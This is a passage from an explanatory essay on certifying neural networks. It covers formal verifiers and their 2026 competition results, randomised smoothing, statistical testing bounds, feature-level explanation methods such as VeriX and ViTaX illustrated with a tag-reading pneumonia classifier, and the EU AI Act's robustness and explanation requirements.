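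Another way is to split the problem. In the example with changes of 0.3, one half covers values of $b$ from −0.3 to 0. There, $a+b$ is at least 0.4 and $a-b$ is at least 0.7, so $y$ is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, so $y$ is at least 0.1 over the whole range, which the single calculation could not prove. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. The number of parts can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so even a complete verifier may run out of time.

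### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verification teams compare their tools every year on a common set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tool combines formula-based bounds with splitting.

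The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Progress is also clear on a set of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. When researchers first checked these networks, some proofs took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

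Small networks can also be hard to verify. Two vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because their designers cut the number of layers to make them easier to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties for them, each allowing a change of only one brightness level out of 255. The designers had also removed the easiest problems, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher. The competition included no general-purpose language model.

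Developers can train a network to be easier to certify, but it then makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used to test FastSHAP, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were both correct and robust to changes of two brightness levels. For changes of eight levels, the figures for a separately trained network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks, 5% of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

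A proof can also be wrong because of a bug in the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including one from α,β-CROWN. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, far more than the winner. However, that problem set contains few if any known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten bad answers on other problem sets. Its perfect score could reflect a real advance or a bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, had no recorded errors. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that it matters less who or what wrote the verifier.

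Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, so an output very close to the boundary can land on the other side when the network runs.

### Guarantees from random samples

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if the most common category wins with probability at least $p$, which must be above one half, no change smaller than

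$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. If $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius $R$ is 0.58.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A radius of 0.58 allows one pixel to change by up to 0.58 if the others stay the same. If all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 greyscale image change equally, each can change by at most 0.0026, which is less than one brightness level.

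The method works on networks too large for an exact verifier, but it may need 100,000 runs of the network to certify one image. Because it estimates $p$ from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being false. The certificate applies only to the vote over noisy copies of the image, not to the original network's answer, and noise can make that vote less accurate.

Ordinary testing can provide a different guarantee, a limit on the overall failure rate. To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs enough failure-free tests that a worse model would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

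$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n \le 0.05$$

This gives $n\approx 30{,}000$. A test planned to allow one failure needs about 47,000 cases. Each case needs a correct answer for comparison, and for X-rays a radiologist may have to provide it.

The calculation assumes that the developer picks the cases independently and at random from the population that the model will serve, so thirty thousand images from Mount Sinai and the NIH would not support a claim about the model's reliability in Indiana. The limit is also an average over all patients. If 2% of patients have portable X-rays and all the failures are among them, an overall failure rate of one in 10,000 means a rate of one in 200 for those patients.

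### Certifying the tag-reading classifier

A model can pass a strict robustness check and still be unfit to use. Suppose a pneumonia classifier computes the score

$$s = 2T + L - 1$$

where $T$ is the average brightness of the corner that may contain a hospital tag, and $L$ is the average brightness of the area of the lung where an opacity would appear. A positive score means pneumonia. If every pixel may change by up to 0.03, or about eight brightness levels, $T$ and $L$ can each change by 0.03, so the score can change by at most 0.09.

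| Patient | $T$ | $L$ | Score | Bounds on the score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.31 to 1.49 | Right |
| Healthy, no tag | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.99 to −0.81 | Right |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.49 to −0.31 | Wrong |
| Healthy, tag | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 to 0.99 | Wrong |

If 95% of the pneumonia images in a test set have the tag and 5% of the healthy ones do, the classifier gets 95% of the images right. A verifier can prove that the classifier is locally robust on every one of those images. At a hospital that doesn't use the tag, the classifier would miss every case of pneumonia, and small pixel changes would not alter those wrong answers either.

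Relying on the tag may even help a model pass certification, because a change of 0.03 can't hide a bright metal tag but might hide a faint opacity. Removing the tag changes $T$ by 0.9, thirty times the certified amount, so the certificate doesn't cover images from a hospital without tags.

A verifier could expose the fault if someone used it to try to prove a different property, namely that the diagnosis stays the same whatever the corner contains. For the first patient in the table, letting $T$ take any value from 0 to 1 gives scores from −0.4 to 1.6, so the verifier would return a counterexample. Unlike ablation, whose result depends on what replaces the tag, this check covers every possible replacement. But the reviewer must already suspect the corner, so it would make sense to use an explainer to find candidate regions and a verifier to check them.

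### The two approaches side by side

| | Learned explainer | Formal verification | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | These parts of the input influenced the output | No input in a stated range breaks a stated property | The failure rate is below a stated limit, with stated confidence |
| Inputs covered | Those that someone explains | Every input in the range, usually close to one image | The population that supplied the sample, on average |
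| Who specifies the property | Nobody in advance, but a reviewer judges the result | The developer or auditor, before the check | The developer or auditor, who defines a failure and the population |
| Cost | Often hours of training, then a fraction of a second per input | Seconds to hours per property, and too much for the largest networks | Tens of thousands of labelled cases for a low limit |
| Meaning of a pass | The reviewer noticed nothing wrong | The property holds, if the verifier is sound | The rate is probably below the limit while the population stays the same |

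The third row matters most for unknown faults, because a verifier answers only the question that someone gives it.

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a way to specify safety without listing possible faults. They compare the model, $f$, with a reference model, $f_0$, that people already trust, such as a standard medical risk score, and find where the two disagree most:

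$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the disagreement and $\mathcal{C}$, the certification set, contains every input the model could conceivably meet. It should include improbable ones, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, and groups missing from the training data. Most neural network verification, by contrast, looks only at small regions around known inputs.

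The method would catch the tag reader without any prior information about tags. If the reference model uses only the lung, with the score $L-0.35$, the difference between the two scores is $2T-0.65$. This is largest when $T=1$, so the models disagree most on images with the brightest possible corner.

The calculation is exact and fast only for simple models, such as decision trees and sums of separate functions like this one. Wei and colleagues can give bounds for large collections of trees, but they leave tailored methods for neural networks to future work. Even when the calculation is exact, the method is a form of screening. They warn that a large disagreement is only a reason to investigate, since the new model may have learned something useful.

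### Sets of features that provably fix the answer

A verifier can also help produce explanations. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a skin-disease model that diagnoses patients differently when they have similar lesions but different skin tones. The model's explanation mentions only the lesions, which hides this bias. The VeriX system returns a set of features with a guarantee that if these stay fixed, no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in the other features can alter the answer.

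VeriX goes through the features one at a time. It lets the current feature vary, together with all those it has already found irrelevant, and uses a verifier to check whether the answer can change. If not, the feature is irrelevant. If so, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows one way to change the answer.

For the tag reader's first patient, with $T=0.9$ and $L=0.6$, the procedure gives these explanations (brightness always stays between 0 and 1):

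| Allowed change | Feature tested first | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Either | Empty |
| 0.5 | Lung | Tag |
| 0.5 | Tag | Lung |
| 1 | Either | Tag |

When the allowed change $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, the classifier is robust, so there is nothing to explain. Wu and colleagues point out that such cases need a larger $\varepsilon$.

The third row is more worrying. VeriX tests the tag first and lets it fall to 0.4, which leaves a score of $0.8+0.6-1=0.4$, so the tag counts as irrelevant. When it then lets the lung vary too, the score can fall to −0.1, so the lung becomes the whole explanation. The guarantee is true, but a reviewer who saw only the lung highlighted would probably approve a model that gives the tag twice as much weight. Wu and colleagues order the features by how sensitive the output is to each, to keep explanations small. Testing the least influential features first would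 leave the tag until last here and expose it. A reviewer could also ask for several explanations, each made by testing the features in a different order.

Computing time limits the method more than theory does. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that any verifier that can hold some features fixed can produce such explanations, using at most one query per feature. Earlier methods, which allowed changes of any size, could handle networks with about 20 ReLUs. By limiting the size of the changes, Huang and Marques-Silva explained the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs but only five inputs. If a query runs out of time, their method keeps the feature in the explanation, so the guarantee still holds but the explanation may be longer than necessary.

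An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 50,000 queries. At one second each, they would take 14 hours, whereas a trained explainer needs a single pass.

### Explaining resistance to one dangerous mistake

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) criticises VeriX for treating all mistakes alike. For a car, mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 60 km/h limit. VeriX's explanation depends on whichever wrong answer is easiest to reach, even if that answer is fairly harmless.

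In ViTaX, a system by Wang and colleagues, the user specifies the dangerous answer. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that answer, then looks for the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change by $\varepsilon$ without producing it. Adding pixels to the run can only make the mistake easier to produce, so ViTaX can find the length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, which takes about 16 queries for 50,000 pixels. Wang and colleagues report that its explanations were over 30% more faithful than existing methods'.

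VeriX highlights pixels that must stay fixed, while ViTaX highlights sensitive pixels that can change without causing the named mistake. ViTaX also keeps every other pixel fixed, and the condition in its experiments rules out only the named answer, so the altered stop sign could still be classified as a third sign. A hospital would naturally choose to rule out "healthy" for a patient with pneumonia. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, the tag reader would also pass that check whenever the tag is present.

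### Explanations with a statistical guarantee

Trained explainers can get a weaker guarantee with much less computation. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold on held-out examples so that it works for a chosen share of new ones. The method takes any explainer's scores, keeps only the highest-scoring parts of the image, and replaces the rest with a neutral value. The aim is for the kept parts to reproduce the classifier's original answer at least, say, 95% of the time.

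For each held-out image, the method finds the highest threshold at which the kept parts still give the original answer. With 1,000 images and a 95% target, it then chooses one threshold low enough to preserve the original answer for about 950 of them.

Even random scores can meet the target, because the threshold drops until the explanation covers most of the image. It is therefore more useful to compare how much of the image each explainer has to keep. Across six image collections, FastSHAP generally kept the least of the five explainers tested, and Kernel SHAP kept far more. This is some of the best evidence for using a trained explainer over methods that start from scratch for each image, although it measures how compact the explanations are, not whether they help anyone find a fault.

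When Alkhatib and Lowry scored whole segments instead of single pixels, the success rate was closer to the target. One possible reason is that revealing more of an image can change the classifier's answer. The guarantee requires any threshold below an image's own limit to work for that image, but it might not if revealing more changes the answer.

If hidden pixels turn black, this kind of guarantee can reveal that the tag reader depends on the tag. With only the lung visible, the first patient's score is −0.4, too low for "pneumonia", so a region that reproduces that answer has to include the tag. But a completely black image already gives "healthy", so the explanation of a missed pneumonia case could be an empty region. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, and the source changes when a model moves to another hospital.

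### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

All these methods use a proof to check or produce an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an explanation to shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each.

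The simplest way to prove a network reliable is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues found that the networks give most weight to the largest number and then copy it to the output. A proof based on this finding can check a few numbers at a time and bound the worst effect of the rest, which takes much less computation.

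In a comparison of 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave a higher guaranteed accuracy. The proof provides a test that most explanations lack. If the account of how the network works is wrong or omits something important, the proof fails or guarantees only a very low accuracy, however convincing the account sounds.

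The main obstacle is that a trained network never follows its mechanism exactly. Its parameters contain many small deviations with no apparent pattern, and a short proof must allow for the worst possible combination of them. These allowances grow as they pass through the network. They were already a serious problem for models with one layer, so the method is far from proving anything useful about a chest X-ray classifier. The method also needs a precise definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for finding the largest number in a list but not for detecting pneumonia.

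### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires both explanation and robustness from systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them. These must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, so they need not describe the model's computation.

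The right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. It generally doesn't apply to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. For example, if a pneumonia classifier sold as a medical device classifies a patient's X-ray, the patient usually wouldn't have this right.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require a formal proof. Under the Act, an explanation can't replace these requirements, so the Act avoids the mistake that Hankins feared.

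Under the original timetable, developers would have to meet the requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 and for regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.
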